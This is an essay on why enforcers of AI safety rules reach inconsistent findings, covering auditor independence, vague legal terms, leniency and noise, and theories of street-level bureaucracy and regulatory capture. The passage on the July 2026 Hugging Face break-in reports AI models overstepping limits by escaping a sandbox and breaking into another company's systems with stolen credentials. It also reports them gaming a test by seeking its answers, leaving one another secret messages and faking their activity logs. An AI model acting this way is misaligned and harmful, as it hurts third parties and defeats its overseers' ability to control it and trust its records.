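# Discretion and inconsistency among frontline enforcers of AI safety rules

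## Who enforces AI safety rules, and where they must use judgment

AI safety rules are the laws, codes and company policies that require developers of advanced AI systems to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and report serious failures. A frontline enforcer decides whether a developer has met a rule in a particular case. The enforcer may be a government official, an auditor, an outside evaluator, a compliance officer employed by the developer, or a red-teamer, who deliberately attacks or misuses an AI system to find its failures before others do.

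Two enforcers can apply the same rule to the same facts and reach different findings. Most of the evidence on why this happens, and what reduces it, comes from food, building, environmental and bank inspection, where the question is old. Enforcement of AI safety rules is only a few years old.

### Who employs, pays and can dismiss them

| Enforcer | Employer | Who pays | Who can end the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
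| Staff of the EU AI Office and of national authorities | European Commission or a member state | Taxpayers | The employer, under civil-service rules |
| Staff of the US and UK government institutes | US Commerce Department; UK science and technology department | Taxpayers | The government; a developer can also refuse access |
| Third-party auditors | An audit firm or nonprofit | Usually the auditee, the company under audit | The auditee, by hiring someone else next time |
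| Outside evaluators | Research groups such as METR and Apollo Research | Grants, fees, or free use of models | Funders, or a developer that withdraws access |
| Red-teamers | The developer or a contractor | The developer | The developer |
| Compliance officers | The developer | The developer | The developer, within whistleblower law |

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models across the EU, while national authorities handle most other uses of AI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute both test models, and both have relied on developers' consent for access to unreleased ones. In California, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives incident reports, the Attorney General can sue, and the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

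Evaluators employed by a government may not control the tests they work on. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traced the part that each of ten government institutes played in three joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for one exercise and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no document shows it running a model. The paper defines an evaluator as independent only if it can use its own judgment and publish without undue influence, has the means to run and repeat its tests, and can keep operating from year to year. Few of the people in the table meet all of these conditions.

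Auditors check a company's claims and practices against a standard, and evaluators measure what a model can do, though their work overlaps. Both need the developer's agreement to see anything that is not public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant this access through bespoke contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that they keep substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Career incentives also favor developers. Kahn (2026) notes in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that people with the right mix of technical and governance skills are scarce, and that the companies they would audit often lure them away with lucrative offers.

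In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that give the state some oversight of private auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems under state criteria for expertise and independence, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' summary, the bill's June 2026 text made violations grounds for removal from the registry and barred auditors from negotiating for a job with an auditee during the audit. Audits remain voluntary, CIO Dive notes.

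The law also protects these people unevenly. California forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks, but the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds no such protection for outside evaluation providers. A developer's own compliance officer is therefore better protected from retaliation than an outside evaluator, even though the evaluator's independence is supposed to be the safeguard.

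### Phrases that leave a choice

Discretion is the freedom to choose among several decisions that the rules allow or cannot rule out. It enters AI rules mostly through adjectives.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to compliance, adds detail but still uses terms that require judgment. Companies that sign it must determine whether a model's systemic risks are "acceptable", and in most cases must bring in "adequately qualified" external evaluators. Officials at the AI Office have to decide what counts as adequate for each model at the time they review it.

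California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were "reasonable under the circumstances". Large developers must also send California summaries of the risks from their internal use of their own models. These are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses, according to the statutory wording on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

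The Act's central duty is even more open. Each large developer must publish a safety framework, a written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but they choose the content. An enforcer therefore has to hold a company to its own wording, which can be as vague as any statute's. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company deploy a model with "High" capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. A committee of OpenAI staff advises on whether they do, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

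New York's legislature first passed a broader standard. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law close to California's, with duties that start in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois statutes, all three of which rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's enforcers will therefore not have to decide which risks are unreasonable, but they also cannot act against a developer for deploying a model that creates one.

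### A precise rule and its gap

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows what can happen when legislators write the narrower kind of rule. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only way out was an internal service for fetching software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

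SB 53 obliges developers to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm, where "catastrophic" means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage;
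- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes this, as most observers do, to the definition's focus on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and on behaviour outside an evaluation.

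That reading is hard to dispute for three of the four kinds of event. No account of the break-in mentions a death, an injury or anything near a billion dollars in damage, so an official who found the incident alarming had no discretion to treat it as reportable on those grounds.

The deception clause is harder to apply. KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the test was meant to measure hacking, so it is debatable whether it was "designed to elicit" deception of OpenAI's own monitors. METR, a nonprofit that led an outside investigation, reported in late August that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Snow had given the state's answer before that report appeared. Another official who had read it could arguably have decided that the exclusion did not apply, and would then have had to judge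 whether the behaviour "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe. The definition was narrow and did not cover most of the facts, but it still required judgment about some of them.

Under SB 53, someone who works for the developer first decides whether an incident qualifies for reporting. A report must state "the reasons the incident qualifies", according to the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The Act has no form for explaining why an incident does not qualify, so when a company decides not to report, Cal OES has nothing to review. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

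Broader wording would have covered the break-in but required more judgment in other cases. Signatories of the EU Code must report a "serious cybersecurity breach" within five days. A swarm of agents inside another company's production database presumably qualifies, but two conscientious officials could disagree about an agent that guesses one password and logs out again. Such terms can also remain unsettled for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, compares the framework's undefined "critical safety incident" with the 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

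### Leniency and noise

Inconsistency means different findings on the same facts under the same rule, depending on who decides or when. Discretion makes inconsistency possible but not certain, since enforcers may all use their discretion in the same way. Inconsistency has two parts, leniency and noise, which call for different remedies. Leniency is a stable tendency of one enforcer or agency to find fewer or milder violations than others would on the same facts. Noise is the variation among the judgments different enforcers would make of the same case.

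A standard piece of statistics ties these to accuracy. Take the error in each score, meaning the auditor's score minus the correct one. The average error is the bias, and the variance of the errors around that average is the noise variance. Then

mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

In the invented example below, three auditors each rate the safety practices of four companies from 0 to 10, and a company passes with 5 or more. The last column shows the correct score, which nobody would know in practice.

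| Company | Auditor A | Auditor B | Auditor C | Correct score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W | 8 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| X | 9 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Y | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Z | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Auditor A is lenient by 3 points on average, and B and C by 0. The twelve errors average +1, so the squared bias is 1. The squared errors average 4, and subtracting the squared bias leaves a noise variance of 3.

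The noise variance of 3 has two parts. The first comes from differences in leniency. A's average score is 2 points above the panel's average of 6, and B's and C's are each 1 point below it. The average of 2², 1² and 1² is 2, so differences in leniency account for two thirds of the noise variance. The remaining 1 is scatter that no auditor's general habits explain. B, for instance, is harsh on X and generous to Y and Z. Subtracting 3 points from all of A's scores would remove the differences in leniency, but B and C would still disagree about which companies should pass. They have the same average and pass the same number of companies, but B passes Y and Z while C passes X and Y.

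The auditors' leniency relative to one another and the remaining scatter can be calculated without the correct scores in the last column. Those scores are needed only to measure the bias the whole panel shares. This helps with AI, where the correct score is usually in dispute, but it works only if several auditors score the same company. If each company has one auditor, a 9 for company X could reflect good practice or auditor A's leniency.

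### What inconsistency costs, and why discretion stays

The plainest cost is unfairness. Company X passes under A and C and fails under B, having done nothing different.

Auditor shopping makes matters worse because it turns inconsistent scoring into lenient scoring. Suppose companies can guess how each auditor will score them and hire the most generous. All four choose A, and published scores run 3 points too high. If a regulator removed A from the register, the companies might then pick whichever of B and C suits them. The scores would be 4, 6, 8 and 5, an average of 0.75 too high, although neither remaining auditor is lenient, and Company Z would pass when it should fail. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop auditor shopping. This example suggests that removing lenient auditors would not be enough while companies still choose their own.

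Inconsistent scoring also hurts outsiders who rely on the results. Kahn says insurers and large business customers are likely to demand audits before they cover or buy AI systems, and they would be pricing risk on scores that depend partly on who did the scoring. The public has little other information to check those scores against. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. Johnson (2025) explained before the law took effect that the annual report Cal OES will issue from 2027 will be anonymized, so readers will not learn which models posed the threat.

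Rules should leave enforcers some room for judgment. Brundage and colleagues want a standard audit process, but they also want auditors to choose their own methods and criteria and to widen the scope when they find a reason to. A company that knows the exact test can prepare for it and little else. Audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes the model or the software around it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, however, argues in CIO Dive's report that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations. The two views are compatible if the rules define the expected results and auditors decide how to check for them, but nobody has yet written such expectations for most of the risks in question.

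Precise rules are also slow to fix. After the break-in, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Under a vaguer rule, an official could have demanded a report in July.

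California's existing law still needs people to run it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), lists early decisions the state faces: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how to triage information about incidents. According to the report, these decisions will likely shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

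## What theories of frontline work and regulatory capture predict

Two bodies of theory address how enforcers use the discretion a rule leaves them. Theories of frontline work grew out of studies of police officers, teachers and judges in American cities, and they attribute uneven decisions to working conditions. Theories of regulatory capture come mainly from economists who studied regulated industries, and they attribute lenient decisions to what an industry can offer or withhold. Neither was developed with AI auditors in mind, and parts of the argument reverse when the inspected party is richer and better informed than the inspector.

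### How shortcuts become policy

In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1969) used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal with citizens constantly, work with a good deal of independence and can seriously affect those citizens' lives. His examples were police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. They have too little time and information, and they face threats to their safety or authority and expectations that are vague, contradictory or unattainable. They cope by relying on simplifications (mental categories that make a case quicker to read) and routines (habitual ways of handling it). For example, a policeman breaking up a bar fight may have no time to find out who started it, so he arrests both parties.

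*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) developed this into a general theory. It starts from the discretion of frontline workers, which Lipsky thought more rules would not remove. For example, American welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could follow only the most basic ones. Federal civil-rights compliance officers had so many duties that they were free to set their own priorities.

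Frontline workers are always short of time. A legal-aid lawyer with 80 to 100 clients might be actively working for a dozen of them, and an observer of one court found that 72 percent of cases took a minute or less. Hiring more staff helps less than one would expect, because demand for a free service grows to meet the supply. Lipsky compares this to the Long Island Expressway, where each new lane drew more drivers until the trip to New York took as long as before. A new social worker mostly takes over files that colleagues had not been working on, so more clients get some attention but the average client gets no more than before.

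The goals of the work also conflict. Legislators who cannot agree often leave their disagreement to the agency, where the worker handling each case has to resolve it. Workers do this by adopting a narrower idea of the job than the official one. Lipsky notes that an officer who privately thinks of his job as keeping the peace can watch an offence, make no arrest and feel he has done well, while an onlooker would call it negligence. Workers keep these private definitions because giving them up would bring back the strain of conflicting goals.

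Supervisors could correct this if they could judge the quality of the work, but mostly they cannot. A rising arrest rate, for example, may mean better policing or more crime. Agencies therefore measure what is easy to count, and staff change how they work to improve those numbers. In an employment office that the sociologist Peter Blau studied, counselors began to favor people who were easy to place once they were judged by placement rates. Housing inspectors can look more productive by visiting more buildings, spending less time in each and lowering their standards.

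Most clients of these agencies have nowhere else to go, so an agency that treats them badly loses nothing, whereas a business would lose customers. *Rationing Services*, a chapter of Lipsky's book, describes how agencies ration nominally free services by charging money, making clients wait, withholding information and humiliating them. New York City cut its acceptance rate for new welfare cases at seven centers by 17 percent by requiring more documents and asking more questions.

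Under these pressures the staff's routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". In 1968 Boston's housing authority, which was under federal pressure to integrate its projects, tried to stop its employees from choosing tenants. Applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy ratios, and anyone who refused went to the bottom of the list. The plan failed. Many employees disliked the rule, and they were swamped with applications. They read its exceptions generously, told favored applicants how to qualify as emergencies and mislaid other people's files.

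Lipsky assembled his theory from other researchers' studies of single professions, and he called the early version tentative. His central claim, that the structure of the work matters more than the worker's character, has held up fairly well. *Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level* (2025), a review of 165 studies, links most coping behavior to organizational and environmental factors. Researchers often stress personal factors, but the review found no association between these and most coping behavior. If auditors are similar, hiring more conscientious people would make less difference than changing auditors' workload or who pays them.

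### Toward, away from and against the client

Researchers call these responses coping. Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues (2015), in *Coping During Public Service Delivery*, sorted the research published between 1981 and 2014 into three families. Staff move toward clients when they bend a rule or work overtime for them. They move away when they ration their time or tell people to come back tomorrow. They move against clients when they apply a rule rigidly or turn aggressive. A breakdown by profession comes from Tummers (2015), in *Street-level bureaucrats help clients, even in difficult circumstances*, a policy brief on the same project:

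| Profession | Toward clients | Away from clients | Against clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teachers | 69% | 26% | 6% |
| Healthcare professionals | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| Social workers | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| Police officers | 37% | 22% | 41% |

These are shares of the coping behavior described in published studies, so they depend partly on what researchers chose to study. Still, the gap between police officers and teachers is wide, and police work is the closest of the four to inspection.

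Tummers takes the results as good news because they contradict the stereotype of the lazy bureaucrat, but they are less clearly good for inspectors. A teacher who bends a rule for a struggling pupil usually harms nobody, whereas an inspector who does so for a struggling company passes the risk to its customers or neighbors, who are not present. The three families cover whether the client or the worker benefits, but not the effect on the people whom the rule protects.

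The 2025 review adds a fourth family, "moving with clients", in which staff deliberate and cooperate with clients to reach a policy's goals. Joint testing by an evaluator and a developer is much like this. It may well produce better tests, but an evaluator who helped design a developer's safeguards is badly placed to find fault with them.

Managers may encourage the drift toward easy clients. Tummers (2015), in *The effect of coping on job performance*, surveyed social workers and their supervisors at a large California nonprofit. Supervisors gave higher ratings to workers who put motivated clients first, though the link was weaker for experienced staff. A manager at an audit firm might similarly favor auditors who have cooperative auditees and deliver reports on time.

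It is uncertain how much of this applies to inspectors, because few researchers have studied the question. *Law enforcement behaviour of regulatory inspectors* (2022) points out that inspectors fit Lipsky's definition, and that their clients range from firms near bankruptcy to large firms with staff who work only on regulatory matters. *Street-level bureaucrats and regulatory deterrence* (2022) says that inspectors also choose what to inspect, how thoroughly and in what manner. But when Chang and Brewer (2022), in *Street-Level bureaucracy in public administration*, classified 214 articles from 1980 to 2019 by the outcomes they studied, sanctioning appeared three times and enforcement or interaction style twice. Only twelve articles used experiments.

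### How enforcement comes to favor the regulated

Capture means that enforcement shifts toward the interests of the regulated party. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). The state can subsidize an industry, keep out its competitors or fix its prices, so industries have good reason to seek influence over it. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake also organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of ten companies $10 million and benefit each of 100 million people by $5. The total benefit is five times the cost, but every company has reason to hire lobbyists against the rule, while few people have reason to spend an afternoon defending it for a $5 benefit.

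Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers used many trucks, and where railroads carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete. His theory concerns legislation more than inspection, so it does not fully explain leniency at the front line. It even implies that an industry that gets the rules it wants has little need to influence the people who apply them. Stigler would expect changes like New York's removal of the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk, although the removal alone does not show who brought it about.

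An inspector who hopes to work for a company they audit may avoid offending it. But Yeon-Koo Che showed in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (1995) that the prospect of an industry job can also lead regulators to build expertise and monitor more aggressively, since companies pay for people who know the work. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on what the employer values. A developer might hire the evaluator who found its worst flaw if it wants technical skill, but not if it wants lenient treatment from the agency.

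Inspectors who have no interest in changing jobs may still be lenient with a company if they depend on it for information, because strict enforcement could lead it to share less. Companies can also gain control over an agency by submitting more technical material than its staff, or any public-interest group, can digest, as the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010).

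*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), by the legal scholar James Kwak, asks why bank regulators shared so many of the banks' views before 2008. Kwak suggests that regulators lean toward the positions of people they see as members of their own group, regard as higher in status, or know socially. This influence requires neither job offers nor secrecy. It should be strongest where the issue is complicated and the evidence is inconclusive, because a regulator then has to trust somebody.

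This is plausible but hard to test, since a regulator who agrees with an industry may simply have heard a good argument. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the volume in which Kwak's chapter appeared, set a demanding standard of proof: anyone alleging capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Cultural capture is hard to reconcile with the requirement of intent, because an examiner can come to admire a banker without anyone planning it. A lenient finding is weak evidence of capture by itself, since it could equally come from overwork or an honest difference of opinion.

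### The case for cooperation

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), rejected the assumption that a friendly inspector must be a captured one. They wanted regulators to start with persuasion and, only if it fails, escalate to warning letters, civil penalties, criminal charges, and finally the loss of a license. They drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. Part of the reasoning is that companies comply from different motives. *Street-level bureaucrats and regulatory deterrence* lists fear of detection and punishment, a sense of civic duty, and social pressure. Punishing a company that meant to comply can destroy the last two motives.

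The argument also rests on a game that the political scientist John Scholz had applied to enforcement. The numbers in the table below are invented, and only their order matters. The company's payoff comes first and the enforcer's second.

| | Enforcer is flexible | Enforcer is strict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Company evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single encounter, the company scores more by evading whatever the enforcer does, and the enforcer scores more by being strict whatever the company does, so both end up with 1 point when they could have had 3. Repeated encounters can change this. Suppose that after each round there is a 90 percent chance of another, and that an enforcer who catches one evasion stays strict for good. A company that always complies can expect 30 points in total, or 3 points a round for an average of ten rounds. A company that always evades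 gets 5 points a round until it is caught and 1 point a round afterwards. It can expect 14 points if the enforcer catches every evasion, but about 38 if the enforcer catches one in twenty, which is more than it would get by complying. The two strategies score the same when the enforcer catches one evasion in nine. Cooperative enforcement can therefore work, but only if the enforcer has a fair chance of noticing evasion.

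Ayres and Braithwaite saw that the conditions for cooperation also favor capture. An inspector who has known a company for a long time and has discretion can reward its good faith, but can also overlook its bad faith if compromised. Their remedy, tripartism, was to add a public-interest group as a third party. The group would get all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. An inspector tempted by a soft bargain would then risk having the group expose it. Since the company might capture the group too, rival groups should be able to compete for its place.

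Such a group might also block a reasonable settlement, for instance because confrontation attracts members. Sharing information is a harder problem in AI, because giving an outside group everything the regulator has would mean revealing details of unreleased models and, for some tests, instructions for doing serious harm. Regulators could admit only vetted groups, but that would leave fewer rivals to keep the chosen group honest.

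The pyramid is also of little use to a private auditor, who cannot issue warning letters or escalate to fines. The auditor can refuse to approve the company's practices, but may then lose the client.

### What changes when the client is an AI company

Much of Lipsky's argument still applies to frontier AI companies, though he thought his theory applied best to poor people and minority groups, who depend on public agencies and have few resources of their own. The companies, by contrast, are few, rich and better informed than the people who check them.

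The problem of vague goals carries over most clearly to AI safety enforcement. An official whose government wants both safe models and a thriving AI industry is in much the same position as a police officer who must both keep order and enforce every statute. Good work is also hard to measure. An auditor may report no problems because the company is careful or because the auditor looked in the wrong place.

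Scarcity takes a different form in an agency that supervises only a handful of developers. It need not process cases in bulk, as a court does when it gives each defendant a minute, but each case is enormous and may need repeating whenever the model changes. The claim that demand grows with supply holds only in part. Companies do not line up for inspection as patients do for a free clinic, especially if they have to pay for the audit. But there are always more behaviors worth testing, and each new test creates an expectation that somebody will run it. An agency with more staff would therefore probably run more tests before it took more care over each one.

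The claim that clients cannot leave is the reverse of the situation most private enforcers face. A developer can drop its auditor, but the auditor has so few possible clients that it cannot easily drop the developer. Officials with statutory powers are in a stronger position, though they still rely on the company to explain its own systems.

The burdens used to ration access can also fall on the enforcer. Lipsky saw welfare offices impose them on applicants, but a developer can impose them on an evaluator. It can open access only a few days before a release, insist on long confidentiality terms, withhold the most important document and make a basic question sound naive. Lipsky also described police testing whether suspects showed them respect. Here the evaluator has a reason to show the developer respect, because the evaluator needs its permission to work.

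Lipsky also held that clients have little say in how frontline staff see their own role, because staff take their standards from colleagues and the profession. But AI evaluators and developers often share training and a job market, so the clients here are part of the profession that sets the evaluators' standards. Kwak would expect developers in this position to influence evaluators without pressuring them. Lipsky did allow for some client influence, observing that public agencies are somewhat vulnerable to any organized group that can state its demands clearly. AI companies are such a group, unlike most of the poor tenants he studied.

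*Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* points out that Lipsky neglected managers' discretion over how policy works and how much freedom frontline staff have. That discretion can be decisive at AI companies. Where leadership has the final say on safeguards, as under OpenAI's 2025 framework, accurate and consistent evaluations may still have no effect on the decision.

His original account fits some AI enforcement better than it fits the regulation of frontier AI. National authorities in the EU oversee ordinary businesses that use AI, and many of these will be small and unsure what the law requires.

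### Six predictions

The parts of these theories that apply to AI safety enforcement lead to six predictions. Researchers can test them using fieldwork, inspection records and trials from older fields, provided they first specify what would count against each prediction.

1. Enforcers will reach different findings on the same facts. Vague terms allow it, and each person's private idea of the job encourages it. The prediction fails if enforcers who assess the same company independently differ no more than one enforcer does on assessing it twice. Agreement would not prove them right, however. Cultural capture would reduce noise while adding to the bias they share, because everyone would lean the same way.

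2. Attention will drift to what is easy to reach or measure. An auditor can tick off whether a safety framework exists far more quickly than judge whether its safeguards work, and a cooperative auditee is easier to examine than an obstructive one. Evidence against this would be effort that follows risk even where the riskiest items are slow to test and bring no credit. A sharper test is to introduce a new performance count. If work outside the count does not suffer, Lipsky was wrong on this point.

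3. Enforcers under time pressure will make fewer findings. A violation needs evidence and a written defense, while a clean report closes the file. The theory does not make this inevitable, since the policeman at the bar fight saved time by arresting more people. The direction depends on which decision takes less work, and in most inspection that is to find nothing. The prediction fails if hurried inspectors find as much as unhurried ones at comparable sites. Comparability matters, because inspectors may leave their easiest visits for the end of the day.

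4. Findings will be softer where the enforcer depends on the auditee for money, access or a future job. There is a respectable argument on the other side. A lenient auditor's approval is worth little once buyers know about the leniency, so auditors have a reputation to protect, and a firm with many clients can afford to lose one. That argument needs buyers who can detect leniency, and buyers of AI audits mostly cannot. It would count against the prediction if auditors whom the company chooses and pays reported as many problems, on the same facts, as auditors whom somebody else assigns and pays. The comparison also helps to separate capture from coping: softness that follows dependence when workloads are equal points to capture, and softness that follows workload when nobody depends on the auditee points to coping.

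5. Weaker parties will get harsher treatment for the same conduct. They have fewer lawyers, fewer jobs to offer and less ability to waste an inspector's time. Lipsky reported that lower-court judges in New York were lenient with landlords who broke the housing code. But he thought one reason might be that the judges also heard narcotics cases, which made housing offences look minor, and that has nothing to do with the landlords' power. Officials may also gain more credit from catching a famous company than an obscure one. Equal or harsher findings against large companies for equal violations would refute the prediction. A higher violation rate among small firms would not confirm it, since they may really comply less.

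6. Added rules will produce paperwork more than compliance. US veterans' hospitals once had a rule against treating outpatients, with an exception for people awaiting admission. Doctors used the exception for patients whom they did not expect to admit, as Lipsky inferred from what happened when outpatient care became lawful: at one hospital the pre-admission group fell from 122 patients to 73 within five months. The old rule had changed the forms and left the treatment much as the doctors wanted it, probably to the patients' benefit. For AI, the prediction is that a new documentation duty will lengthen safety frameworks and do less for the safeguards they describe. It fails if measurements that do not rely on the company's own documents improve as much as the documents do.

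## What fieldwork with inspectors shows

Inspectors rarely write down why they let something pass. Several researchers have asked building, food and labor inspectors about this, in interviews or while riding along with them. Their findings support some of the six predictions and complicate others, especially the prediction that weaker parties get harsher treatment.

### The cost of applying rules to the letter

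The classic complaint against strict inspection comes from *Going by the Book* (1982), by Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan. A general rule fits some sites badly, so an inspector who enforces every line of it will sometimes force a company to spend money without making anyone safer. Managers who think this has happened to them tend to stop volunteering information and do only what the rule demands. Bardach and Kagan preferred inspectors who could tell serious violations from technical ones, and who would overlook some technical ones in return for cooperation on the rest.

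*Regulatory Implementation* (May 2005) summarizes research by Raymond Burby and colleagues on building regulation in American central cities. The researchers estimated that between 1985 and 1995 the cities with the least by-the-book approach attracted about 9 percent more new single-family houses than those with the most, after allowing for differences in demand, costs and quality of life. They found no effect on apartment buildings. They measured how much was built but not how safe it was.

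### An agency that tried to remove judgment

Belgium set up a single food safety agency after the dioxin contamination scandal of 1999. Its inspectors came from several older services where they had decided most things for themselves. One recalled reporting everything on a bad day and only making a comment on a good one. *Revisiting Lipsky's Dilemmas* (Raone, 2013) describes what happened when the agency tried to stop this, based on 21 interviews with its top managers and with managers and inspectors in one local unit of about 60 staff.

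The agency gave inspectors standard checklists, and in 2007 it weighted the items by importance. The checklist now produces a percentage of non-conformity, which determines whether the business gets a warning or a formal report of an offence. In some kinds of inspection, an inspector who thinks the result is wrong may "diverge" from it, but a superior must approve, and managers track how often each inspector diverges. The chief executive reasoned that if half the inspectors in one province disagreed with the checklist and only 5 percent did in another, businesses were not getting equal treatment.

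Inspectors valued much about the checklists, which reminded them what to look at and gave them something to point to when a business owner took a sanction personally. But they disliked having to mark a doubtful case as simply good or bad. A manager also said that if a question were missing from his list, no one would notice. An AI evaluator with a fixed list of tests would have the same trouble with a new kind of failure.

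Some discretion remained anyway. By the second visit, a business is supposed to have fixed 80 percent of its faults, and inspectors are not allowed to diverge from this rule. One inspector admitted passing businesses that fell short because he knew how bad they had been before. He had told the director general that he disagreed with the rule, and he carried on as he always had.

The agency also set targets for the number of inspections. This comes close to the test proposed earlier for Lipsky's claim that staff neglect whatever managers do not count. Inspectors said the targets encouraged colleagues to choose easy checklists and small businesses. In his old service, one inspector could spend three days on a report about a livestock inspection, but he now felt he could not pursue a suspicion for that long. A unit manager confirmed that he was asking for incomplete inspections, and said it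 was hard to tell people they were doing their job too well. The manager had little reason to invent this, whereas inspectors who resent a reform may exaggerate its harm. The interviews cannot show how many serious violations the agency missed as a result of the targets.

The same manager showed staff anonymous graphs of their results and said that people who gave no fines bothered him as much as people who gave too many. Pulling everyone toward the average should reduce the differences in leniency between inspectors, but if the whole unit is too lenient, it would also press the inspector who is right to become more lenient.

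### Friendly, strict and predictable

Peter May and Robert Wood (2003) studied how inspectors' styles affected homebuilders in western Washington State. According to May's summary, helpful inspectors gave less knowledgeable builders a better understanding of the rules, but conflicting advice from different inspectors, or from one visit to the next, could undo the benefit. This complicates Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to start with persuasion, because a builder who gets friendly advice at one site and a correction order for the same fault at another may conclude that the rule depends on the inspector.

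In a related survey of homebuilders in the region, more than three quarters named inconsistent requirements and inspections as an obstacle to complying. Builders who fail an inspection have a motive to call it inconsistent, and May warns that developers' reports of their own problems could be biased.

An inspector can be friendly and still be consistent. May (2004), in *Compliance Motivations*, measures two separate features of inspectors' style. Facilitation runs from threatening to helpful, and formalism runs from flexible to rigid and picky. Earlier research on Danish farm inspectors had found a similar division. An inspector can therefore explain the rules patiently and still check everything. AI evaluators could likewise give generous explanations without being lenient in their findings.

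It is harder for inspectors to keep their distance when they deal with the same companies for many years. Of the environmental regulators interviewed for *Front-line Regulators and their Approach to Environmental Regulation in Southwest Ohio* (2010), 82 percent thought the businesses they regulated intended to comply. They may well have been right, but building control officers in London also saw themselves as cooperating with the industry before the Grenfell Tower fire. In his doctoral thesis on building inspectors, *At the regulatory front lines*, Wood concluded that they were willing and able to take on more responsibility, provided they also got more training and closer supervision.

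### Colleagues, stories and supervisors

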